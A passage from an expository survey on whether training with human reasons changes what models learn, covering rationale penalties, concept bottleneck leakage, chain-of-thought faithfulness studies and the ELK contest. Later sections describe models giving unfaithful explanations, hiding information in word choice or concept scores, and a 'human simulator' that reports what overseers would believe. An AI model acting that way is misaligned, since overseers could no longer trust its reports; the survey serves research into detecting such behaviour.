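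Intermediate steps remove this obstacle. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) pair up the bits that count and supply the parity of each pair, then the parity of each pair of results, and so on up to the answer. Suppose bits 1, 4, 6 and 7 count and the input is 10010100. Bits 1 and 4 are both one, so their parity is even. Bit 6 is one and bit 7 is zero, so their parity is odd. Combining even with odd gives the answer, odd.

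With 64 relevant bits there are 63 such steps, including the answer. Each depends on two earlier values, so the learner has fewer than 18,000 pairs to consider at any step instead of 10³⁷ subsets. Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn parity from these steps with a polynomial number of examples and weight updates.

The network receives the correct earlier steps in training but has to use its own afterwards, so mistakes can spread. Wies and colleagues show that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. If each of the 63 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 6.3% of the time.

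Their result extends beyond parity. With enough intermediate steps, the network can learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time algorithm to learn from labels alone. As practical evidence, Wies and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model added eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy after training on the intermediate calculations, and about 35% without them.

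Kim and Suzuki show even faster learning in a single-layer transformer, which learns any parity in one gradient update if it receives the correct steps. Part of this speed comes from fixing one component in advance so that it turns any two bits into their parity. Training then only has to find which two positions each step should read. When the model must generate its own steps during training, it can still learn in a few updates if additional data are used to check those steps.

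The parity results support the case for human reasons on tasks with many dependent steps, where ordinary training may fail to find the right function even when the labels determine it. But the person giving the reasons must already know the procedure, since nobody could write out the pair parities without knowing which bits count. The steps must also lead to the answer, so parities of unrelated bits would be useless. For the phishing filter and the X-ray classifiers, by contrast, gradient descent easily found a function that fitted the labels but was wrong.

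## Does training on human reasons change what a classifier learns?

Training on human reasons can change which features a classifier uses, but this does not always make it more accurate. For example, as long as "sent at night" predicts every label, a reason that moves the email filter to "P and U" can't raise its accuracy. The reason improves accuracy only when attackers start sending their emails during office hours.

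Researchers therefore need to report accuracy on data like the training data separately from accuracy under a distribution shift. Many also report agreement with human rationales, meaning how closely the features a model selects or relies on match those a person marked. A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another.

### Penalising the use of irrelevant features

In the method of Ross and colleagues, an annotator marks the features that should not affect the answer. The mark A_nd is 1 if feature d of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The network then minimises

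loss = label loss + λ₁ × sum over n and d of [A_nd × ∂(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/∂x_nd]² + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

Here p₁ to p_K are the network's probabilities for the K classes on example n, and the derivative is the input gradient for feature d. Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to irrelevant features instead of rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones, because a network that gives one class a probability near 1 should barely respond to a small change in any feature.

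In the email example, a person could mark the link (L) and the time of day (N) as irrelevant in all six emails. This adds a penalty of about 97 × λ₁ per email to the "sent at night" setting and none to the "P and U" setting. The ordinary weight penalty is lower for the "sent at night" setting, but the penalty from the marks outweighs this difference unless λ₂ is almost six times λ₁. In most of their experiments, Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 and λ₂ to 0.0001.

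Their main test used handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a random corner. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 3 had a shade of 180 and every 7 a shade of 80. In the test images, the shades were random. A network trained on labels alone got 99.6% of the training images right but 55% of the test images. The same network design reached 96% on ordinary digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96%.

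This is a large gain under distribution shift, but the researchers had added the squares themselves and knew exactly where they were. The shades were also random in the test, so the shortcut could not help there.

Another experiment shows that reasons can change a network's rule without changing its accuracy on similar data. In a set of tiny coloured images, either of two rules predicted every label. One was that the four corner pixels had the same colour, and the other was that three pixels at the top all had different colours. Networks trained on labels alone learned the corner rule every time. Marking the corners as irrelevant made the networks learn the other rule. Fifty marked images, 0.2% of the dataset, were enough if every training batch included some of them.

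The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on held-back data, but if that data comes from the same source as the training data, a shortcut works on it too. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the label and explanation terms about the same size.

They also found a way to do this without human marks. After training one network, they marked the features it relied on most as irrelevant and trained another. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to recover the ordinary accuracy. A person would still have to choose between the two networks, but would not have to explain any example.

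*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a shortcut in real medical data. In a public collection of skin photographs, about half of the benign cases show a coloured patch, such as a plaster, and none of the cancers do. A network trained on the labels learns to treat a patch as a sign that the case is benign.

Their penalty doesn't use gradients. It splits the network's output into a part β that comes from a chosen region S and a remainder, and then adds

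λ × sum over regions of |β(x_S) − target|

to the label loss. For patches the target is zero. Unlike a gradient, which treats each pixel separately, β also covers the combined effect of pixels within the region.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted cancers that are real with the share of real cancers that the network finds. A perfect score is 1. The scores on images without patches show how well the network performs when the shortcut is unavailable.

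| Training | F1, images without patches | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, patched images left out | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Penalty of Rieger and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The new penalty improved the score on both sets of images. However, leaving the patched images out of training gave more than half of the improvement on images without patches. The penalty scored 0.02 higher than this simple alternative, averaged over three runs. The gradient penalty did badly, but Rieger and colleagues had to train it with small batches and could not search widely for good settings because of memory limits.

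People also gave only one instruction, which was to ignore the patches. A program found the patches by looking for regions whose colour differed from the collection's typical skin tone, so nobody had to explain each photograph.

### Do the gains come from the marks?

If marks help by directing a network to the right part of an image, networks that generalise better should also rely more on that part. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

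One task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two medical centres. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one centre, and in the test data 90% came from the other. The marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the centres' X-rays differed. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and boxes marked the signs of disease. The shortcut in this task was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and its relation to the disease was also reversed in the test data. For comparison, the researchers trained and tested networks on balanced versions of both datasets, which had no such shortcut.

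They compared five ways of using the marks:

- Scrambled training shuffles the pixels outside the marked region during training, so the network never sees their normal arrangement.
- Activation difference shows the network both the full image and the scrambled one, and penalises the distance between its internal representations of the two.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell those representations apart, and trains the first network to prevent this.
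- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the marked region.
- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues uses the log probabilities instead.

The table measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the marked region and the most influential pixels, divided by the area the two cover together. The overlap figures are for the networks trained with the shortcut.

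| Training | Heart: balanced AUC | Heart: shifted AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: balanced AUC | Pneumonia: shifted AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled training | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Activation difference | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial training | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
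| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross penalty | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Some methods helped a lot under shift. For pneumonia, the activation-difference penalty raised the AUC from 0.20, far worse than guessing, to 0.68. On balanced data, the marks barely helped, and the activation-difference penalty lowered the AUC on both tasks. The penalty of Ross and colleagues, which had worked well on the digits, did not help with either shortcut.

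Better generalisation did not reliably come with better agreement. The network with the highest AUC on the shifted pneumonia data had the lowest overlap with the boxes. On the heart task, scrambled training gave the best average result under shift, but influence maps showed that the resulting network relied on the shoulders even more than the label-only network did. Accuracy and overlap did rise together on an artificial dataset made by the same team, where the task was to count crosses and ignore a box in the corner.

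Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network that learns a pattern inside the marked region can also respond to similar patterns outside it. Marking a region also can't remove a shortcut that lies inside it. They caution that their samples were small and the shifts large. The influence maps may also be inaccurate, in which case a low overlap would not prove that a network ignored the marked region. Either way, the gain in accuracy under shift is not good evidence that these networks decided as a doctor would.

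### Highlighting the evidence in a text

Rationales for text classifiers are usually highlighted words or sentences. These highlights can contain useful information even when training on them fails. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, Carton and colleagues found that a BERT model trained in the ordinary way classified 68% of proposed answers correctly when given the full passage, and 74% when given only the sentences people had marked.

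They then tried to build this advantage into training. Their model has two parts, an extractor that selects words and a predictor that answers from the selected words. For a text of L words, the standard loss is

label loss + (λ/L) × sum over words of the cross-entropy between the human mark and the extractor's choice

Besides MultiRC, they used FEVER, which asks whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim, and E-SNLI, which asks how one short sentence relates to another. Agreement in the table is the F1 score between the words the model selected and the words that people marked.

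| Measure | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, BERT with labels only | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy, standard rationale loss | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy, best variant | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| Agreement, extractor trained without human marks | 22.2 | 22.6 | 40.6 |
| Agreement, standard rationale loss | 46.5 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| Agreement, best variant | 57.1 | 81.2 | 59.6 |

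The standard loss more than doubled agreement with the words people marked on MultiRC, but accuracy was about a point lower than with labels alone. On E-SNLI, accuracy was almost two points lower. A model can therefore become much better at selecting the words people mark without becoming better at the task.

One cause is that the standard loss treats every error in the selection as equally serious. Removing about 40% of the marked words from the MultiRC rationales eliminated their advantage over the full passage. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A model trained to minimize total errors may therefore leave out too much.

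The rationales also vary in quality. BERT got 26% of the MultiRC examples wrong when it saw only the human rationale, and it would have gotten about a quarter of these right with the full text. One FEVER claim was that the film company Legendary Entertainment belonged to Warner Bros., but the annotator had not marked the sentence that names the company's actual owner, the Wanda Group.

The best variants gave more weight to marked words or selected whole sentences, and they tagged the selected words without hiding the rest. These changes raised accuracy by 3.1 points on MultiRC and 1.3 on FEVER. The gain of 0.4 on E-SNLI was not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues chose the best models from 72 variants each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for E-SNLI, which gives these models some advantage over the baselines. They also tried skipping the rationales from which BERT gave a wrong answer,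 but this had no effect or lowered accuracy, perhaps because it left fewer rationales to learn from.

Tagging does not force the model to use human reasons, because the predictor can still read and rely on the untagged words. Hiding those words would give a stronger guarantee, but the most accurate models did not hide them.

These tests used data similar to the training data, where a shortcut would still work. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) included a test under shift, in which models had to recognise arguments about topics absent from the training data. They compared four small language models on six datasets and used the human marks to guide attention, which determines how much a model draws on each word. To do this, they added a loss equal to the cross-entropy between the attention weights and the marks.

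The marks helped BERT on new topics, but the results were inconsistent across tasks and models. The earlier findings that Kamp and colleagues review are also mixed. Attanasio and colleagues (2022) reported less unintended gender bias and better results on new data in hate-speech detection, while Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found that rationales did not necessarily improve classification on a new domain.

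Kamp and colleagues also tested whether better rationales lead to larger gains. They measured the quality of a rationale by its sufficiency:

sufficiency = probability of the correct label from the full text − probability from the marked words alone

A sufficiency score near zero means that the marked words alone are enough for the model. In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" gave a higher probability of positive sentiment than the full sentence, so the score was below zero. But good sufficiency scores did not predict which models would gain from training on the marked words, so it is hard to know in advance whether a set of marks is worth collecting.

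### Turning sentences into labels

Hancock and colleagues collected reasons as sentences instead of highlights. In their system, BabbleLabble, a program converts each sentence into rules that label other examples. The explanation about "her husband", for example, becomes a rule that labels an example "true" if that phrase is within three words of the second person's name, and otherwise gives no label.

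A parser with 200 hand-written templates converts a sentence into candidate rules, one for each reading it can find. Filters discard any rule that mislabels the example it came from, labels every example the same way, or duplicates another rule. The remaining rules label thousands of unlabelled examples, and a statistical model combines their labels, giving less weight to rules that often conflict with others. The final classifier trains on the combined labels.

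For the task of recognising married couples in news sentences, 30 explanations produced 156 candidate rules, of which only 10% were correct readings of the explanations. Filtering left 19 rules, 84% of them correct. Removing the filters lowered the average F1 score on three tasks from 46.6 to 31.2. With the filters in place, a perfect parser would have raised the average only from 46.6 to 46.8.

The claim that explanations made training 5 to 100 times faster is based on the number of annotator inputs. Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels, so the first two columns of F1 scores below give the fairest comparison by time.

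| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 1,000 labels | Most labels tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 22.8 | 55.0 (10,000 labels) |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 41.9 | 44.5 (3,000 labels) |
| Kinases that act on proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 57.6 | 57.6 (1,000 labels) |

Explanations were more than 50 times as time-efficient as labels on the married-couples task, but only about two and a half times as efficient on the protein task. Ordinary labels did better on every task once there were enough of them, because the rules derived from explanations make mistakes. BabbleLabble also used thousands of unlabelled sentences that the label-only classifier did not, and its score rose as it used more of them.

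All these scores are for data similar to the training data. Hancock and colleagues did not train the classifier to agree with the explanations, and it benefited from evidence that no explanation mentioned. For the disease task, for example, two of its most important features were the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of".

The stated reasons were also often less accurate than similar rules. The researchers searched for rules that differed in one element from a correct reading of a reason, and 57% of the time they found a more accurate one. For example, one annotator explained that "husband" came right before the first person's name. That rule was 13.6% accurate, but the same rule for the second person's name was 66.2% accurate.

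For the phishing filter, this method would use the reason "a stranger asking for a password is phishing" to label every unlabelled email in which a stranger asks for a password. If some of those emails were sent by day, the filter can no longer fit all the labels by learning "sent at night". Otherwise, that shortcut still fits.

### Predicting the explanation

A model can also learn to output reasons along with its answers. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found that this training can strongly affect a model's choices, although in theory its answers and reasons could still follow unrelated rules.

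They trained agents, which learn from rewards for their actions instead of labels, in simulated two- and three-dimensional rooms. An agent had to pick the odd one out among four objects. In the shortcut experiment, the correct object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so relying on any of these features earned the same reward. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature.

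Agents trained on rewards alone mostly went by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. Their loss included the cross-entropy of each word of the explanation, but their reward was unchanged. In the test, where they received no explanations, they chose according to the feature named in their training explanations more than 85% of the time. This held for all three features, with three training runs for each.

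This is some of the clearest evidence that reasons can determine which function an agent learns when several earn the same reward. In a control, the researchers replaced the explanations with random ones from the set possible in any room, and the benefit disappeared. The benefit therefore depended on the content of the explanations, not just on the extra task of predicting them. Giving the agent the explanations as input did not help either, possibly because an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it must predict.

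Explanations also helped on harder tasks. In one, the agent could use a wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture. It had three trials to discover which feature earned a reward, followed by a final trial that counted for more. Only agents given explanations learned to do this.

But a program generated all the explanations, so they always identified the right feature, used consistent language and responded to what the agent had just done. Human annotators could not do this as reliably. Lampinen and colleagues also don't claim that explanations are necessary, since agents might learn most of these tasks with enough data or other techniques.

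Results for language tasks with human explanations have been less encouraging. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) reviews several studies that trained models to write an explanation as well as an answer, none of which found an improvement in task performance. Hase and Bansal call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on how well it does the task. But these null results don't prove that the explanations had no effect on what the models learned, because a model can change its rule without changing its accuracy on similar data, as Ross and colleagues showed with coloured images.

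Hase and Bansal argue that explanations are more promising as inputs. Their model retrieves explanations of past examples that are relevant to a new one and uses them as input when it answers. This avoids asking a person to explain each new example, which would take a lot of work and could reveal the answer. On an artificial task designed to need such information, their method reached over 95% accuracy, while models without explanations stayed below 65%. The method did not improve results on three existing datasets with human explanations.

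They derived six conditions for success from the artificial task and suggest that the real datasets fail at least one. They also point out that a pretrained language model may already contain the information in an explanation, or be able to infer it from the input. A model trained on many warnings about phishing would gain little from an explanation that a stranger's request for a password is suspicious. The explanation could still matter if the training labels favoured a classifier that relied on the time of day.

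### Brain recordings as a source of reasons

People can't always state why they reached a judgement. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to use recordings of brain activity instead. The recordings were fMRI scans, which track brain activity indirectly through blood flow, taken while people judged moral scenarios.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on moral judgements from the ETHICS benchmark, on the brain recordings, or on both. When trained on the recordings, a model received the text of a scenario and predicted the brain activity measured while a person considered it.

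Adding the recordings did not consistently improve accuracy on ETHICS. Karpov and colleagues also calculated a BrainScore, which measures how closely a model's internal activity corresponds to the recordings. Fine-tuning did not significantly improve the BrainScore. Larger models generally did better on both measures.

The BrainScore measures agreement with human reasoning much less directly than highlighted words do, because a scan taken while someone reads and judges a scenario also records activity unrelated to the reasons for the judgement. The training did not make the models measurably more brain-like, so the experiment can't show whether a model that processed moral scenarios as people do would judge them better.

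## Does a model decide by the reasons it is trained to give?

A model can learn to give human reasons without deciding by them, because a rationale is also a label. Training rewards the model for reproducing the rationale, and many functions can do that without using it to choose the answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. A model can give a plausible but unfaithful explanation if it decided on other grounds.

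The risk that a model doesn't decide by the reasons it gives depends partly on how its design connects the reason to the answer. The model can produce the reason alongside the answer, compute the answer from the reason alone, or write the reason first and then answer with access to both the reason and the input.

### An answer and a reason side by side

Suppose the email filter has one output for the label and another for whether a stranger is asking for a password. The label output computes "sent at night" and the reason output computes "P and U", with the same weights as before. Both outputs fit all six training emails, and the losses are the same as for a filter that uses P and U for both. But when a stranger asks for a password by day, this filter labels the email safe, even though its reason output gives 99.3% confidence that a stranger is asking for a password.

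A developer could catch this filter by searching unlabelled emails for ones on which the two outputs conflict. That check fails if both outputs depend on the time of day, because they then never conflict. Such a filter also fits all six labels and all six reasons. It labels the daytime request safe and falsely reports that no stranger is asking for a password, an error nobody will notice without reading the email.

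*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) points out that in this design, the answer stays the same when a user corrects the reported reason, because the model does not compute the answer from that reason.

Learning to give reasons can change a model's answers, as it did for the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained. But the loss does not require this, because a model with separate outputs for answers and reasons can give correct reasons while choosing its answers by a wrong rule.

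It is easier to make the reason follow the answer. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use one model to classify a text and score each word's importance. To train the scores, they fade out the low-scoring words in one copy of the text and the high-scoring words in another, then run both copies through the same model. The scores are good if the model finds the correct class in the first copy but not in the second. The classifier learns from unaltered texts and their labels.

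The resulting marks agreed with human annotations better than those of earlier methods, although the training used no human marks. This method makes explanations more faithful, but it doesn't make the model decide for human reasons. If the method worked perfectly on a filter that used the time of day, the filter would mark the time of day as its reason.

### An answer computed only from concepts

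A concept bottleneck model removes the direct path from the input to the answer. One network, g, turns the input x into a score for each of a list of human concepts. A second network, f, sees only those scores:

answer = f(g(x))

For the email filter, the concepts would be P and U.

Koh and colleagues tested this design on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The other was recognising 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

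They trained the two networks in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, f and g learn together from the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

The table gives their results for birds. For the last column, the researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background in the training images, then swapped the backgrounds in the test images.

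| Model | Error, ordinary photographs | Error, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Labels and concepts side by side | 16.2% | not reported |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottlenecks did worse on ordinary photographs but much better when the background was misleading. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background did not predict them well. The bottlenecks still got almost half of the birds wrong on the misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust.

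Correcting a concept in a bottleneck can change the model's answer, unlike correcting a reason given alongside the answer. On the X-rays, supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. However, one joint model, trained with a low λ, did slightly worse after the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values, evidently because the scores had come to mean something other than those concepts.

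### How other information gets through

A score between 0 and 1 can carry more than one fact. Suppose g gives these scores for the concept "asks for a password":

| | Sent at night | Sent by day |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Does not ask | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Every score is correct when rounded. But f can output "phishing" for 0.99 and 0.02 and "safe" for 0.98 and 0.01, which computes "sent at night" exactly. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates it with a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". Leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly harm accuracy.

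In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found signs of leakage in the X-ray task. They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared each with a model given that concept's true value. The models given the true values had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade. The jointly trained bottlenecks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their scores must have contained more information than the concept alone.

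Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only sound version, because f is trained only on true concepts and so cannot learn a code hidden in the scores. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential training is not safe, even though g learns its concepts before any training on the task. They trained a bottleneck model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed all fours and fives from the data. The true concepts were then always "no", so the best possible accuracy should have been 50%, but the model reached 69%. A score for "is a four" also reflects how much a digit resembles a four, and this resemblance helps to separate odd digits from even ones.

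Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another of their experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the third number.

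Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f removes much of this information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back down to about 50% on datasets designed so that the concepts contained no information about the label. Rounding doesn't always remove all the information, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together describe a digit surprisingly well. Models that select words and answer from those words alone have a similar weakness. Brinner and Zarrieß note that the selector can encode the answer in its choice, for example by picking a particular kind of word for each class.

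A later method penalises the extra information directly. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, pull each score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and add random noise so that small differences are harder to read. For yes/no concepts, the loss is in effect

label loss + β × concept loss + γ × sum over concepts of (score − target)²

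They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about properties outside the concept list that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one trained under the strongest penalty they tried. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalty |
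|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The penalty eliminated leakage on the simple images, but accuracy collapsed because the listed concepts were not enough for the task. On real photographs, the penalty removed only part of the leakage.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does. An energy-based model scored almost zero, the lowest of four designs, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

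### Concepts detected from the wrong evidence

Even without a hidden code, g may detect a concept by a shortcut. A concept is also a label, so training on "asks for a password" leaves open how the network recognises such a request, just as training on "phishing" leaves open how it recognises phishing.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in the bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Koh and colleagues had given every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, even where a leg or wing was out of sight. Those labels match what annotators saw in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet the bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues reproduced them about 97% of the time. A model that only looked for the named features could not match the labels that often, but a model that recognised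 the species from any available cue and then reported that species' usual features could. Such a model would derive its reasons from its answer.

The models also classify birds more accurately than the true concepts allow. Classifiers that received only the annotators' marks for each photograph identified at most 37.5% of the birds, while common concept models exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit, since a single annotator marked each photograph and made mistakes. But when they restricted g to small patches of the image, the accuracy they could recover from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Most of the extra information had therefore come from elsewhere in the photograph.

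Small patches didn't ensure that the model used the right part of the image. Some scores for the body, wings and tail depended on the bird's head. In a related design that stores each concept as a list of numbers, covering the relevant body part barely changed the concept's score.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that not all leakage is a fault. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales has to get that information some other way or lose accuracy. The essay proposes judging a model by whether its answers improve as people supply more true concepts, and training it to answer well when they supply all of them.

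This is a reasonable standard for a model that works alongside an expert, but it is too weak to rule out shortcuts, because the leaked information could be the missing scales or the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model that writes a chain of thought before answering has a looser connection between reason and answer, because it can still read the original question. The answer can depend on the written reasoning, but the model could also write that a stranger is asking for a password and then decide from the time stamp.

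In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models report what influenced them. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. According to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), models disclosed the hint in only 1–20% of cases.

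The same paper cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 more recent models with publicly available weights, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than size did. Such percentages are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the hints and on how researchers decide whether a text admits to using one.

When a model's explanation leaves out a hint the model used, the explanation is incomplete, but the written steps may still have affected the answer. Researchers can test this by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment of this kind, in which changes affected the answer only when they were made in the first 70–85% of the reasoning. The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer, though it wasn't a complete record of the decision.

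Training on answers alone can weaken the connection between the reasons a model gives and how it decides. The paper cites another 2026 result in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. Rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable can also make that reasoning less informative, because a model can get the reward by changing what it writes instead of how it decides.

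The strongest reason for optimism is that some tasks require the written steps. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. But if it has to add long numbers or find the parity of many bits, it may be unable to get the answer without writing intermediate results and reading them back. The steps must then contain real information, and false ones would lead to wrong answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defended a similar view in its 2025 post *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

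This argument applies best to tasks with many dependent steps. It gives little assurance about a phishing filter, since a network can recognise a night-time email without writing out any reasoning. Even when a task does require written steps, people may not be able to read them, because a model could in principle write them in a private code.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

The same problem comes up in theoretical discussions of models that know more than the people who train them. In an online discussion, someone proposed training an oracle, a system that answers questions about the future, to explain its predictions. People would reward correct predictions and penalise explanations that sounded suspicious. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, replied that nothing in this scheme makes the explanations match the oracle's actual reasoning, so they would be a poor guide to how it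 behaves in new situations. She contrasted the scheme with imitative generalisation, a proposal in which people use the explanations to make the predictions themselves.

Christiano's worry that a model may learn to give whatever answer looks best to people applies here. In one of his examples, two models receive video of recent events and answer questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Both predict what will happen. The honest model then translates that prediction into words, while the other gives the answer it predicts a human labeller would give. If someone blackmails Alice in a way that labellers would miss, only the honest model's answers reveal it.

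Training may favour a model that predicts human answers over one that translates its knowledge honestly. Labellers sometimes make mistakes, and the predicting model reproduces them, so it fits the training data better. It may also be simpler. In Christiano's illustration, knowledge of the world takes N bits to specify, and honest translation into language takes another 10,000. Predicting human answers takes only 1,000 bits beyond the N, because knowledge of the world already includes knowledge of how people talk. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours prediction by 9,000 bits.

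Christiano suggests giving one model both ways of answering and requiring them to agree on questions people have checked carefully. The two answering parts take 11,000 bits to specify. But very few possible descriptions of people would make the two agree, so the requirement supplies about 10,000 bits of the model's information about people. That brings the total to N + 1,000 bits, the same as for prediction alone.

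At best, this removes the disadvantage of honesty. To favour the honest part, Christiano would add questions that people usually get wrong and supply answers from a more thorough investigation. The numbers are invented, and he thought the details of the proposal were unlikely to hold up.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest to find other ways to get a model to report the information it has. In the standard example, a camera monitors a diamond, and a thief may have tampered with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. If the diamond has been stolen, a "direct translator" reports the theft, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the picture, that the diamond is safe.

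One idea was to reward answers that vary with the system's internal state, because the direct translator's answers differ between a real diamond and a faked picture of one, while the human simulator's do not. But a human simulator could make its answers vary without becoming honest, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose one of the situations that fit the picture and then describing it.

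Another idea was to reward answers that help a second AI system with some task, since true answers should be more useful than random ones. The model could defeat this by hiding information in its choice of words. Removing variations in wording and requiring consistent answers would make this harder, but the model might still encode information in invented details that nobody could check. The Alignment Research Center considered this last possibility a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only in such cases.

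The contest's organisers received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes, and described counterexamples to the main types. These counterexamples show that a dishonest model could pass each test, but not that training would produce such a model.

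## Do stated reasons steer language models where examples are ambiguous?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on example conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want. These conversations often show the right response without the reasons for it. Such fine-tuning is a form of label-only training, so several rules of conduct can fit the same conversations equally well.

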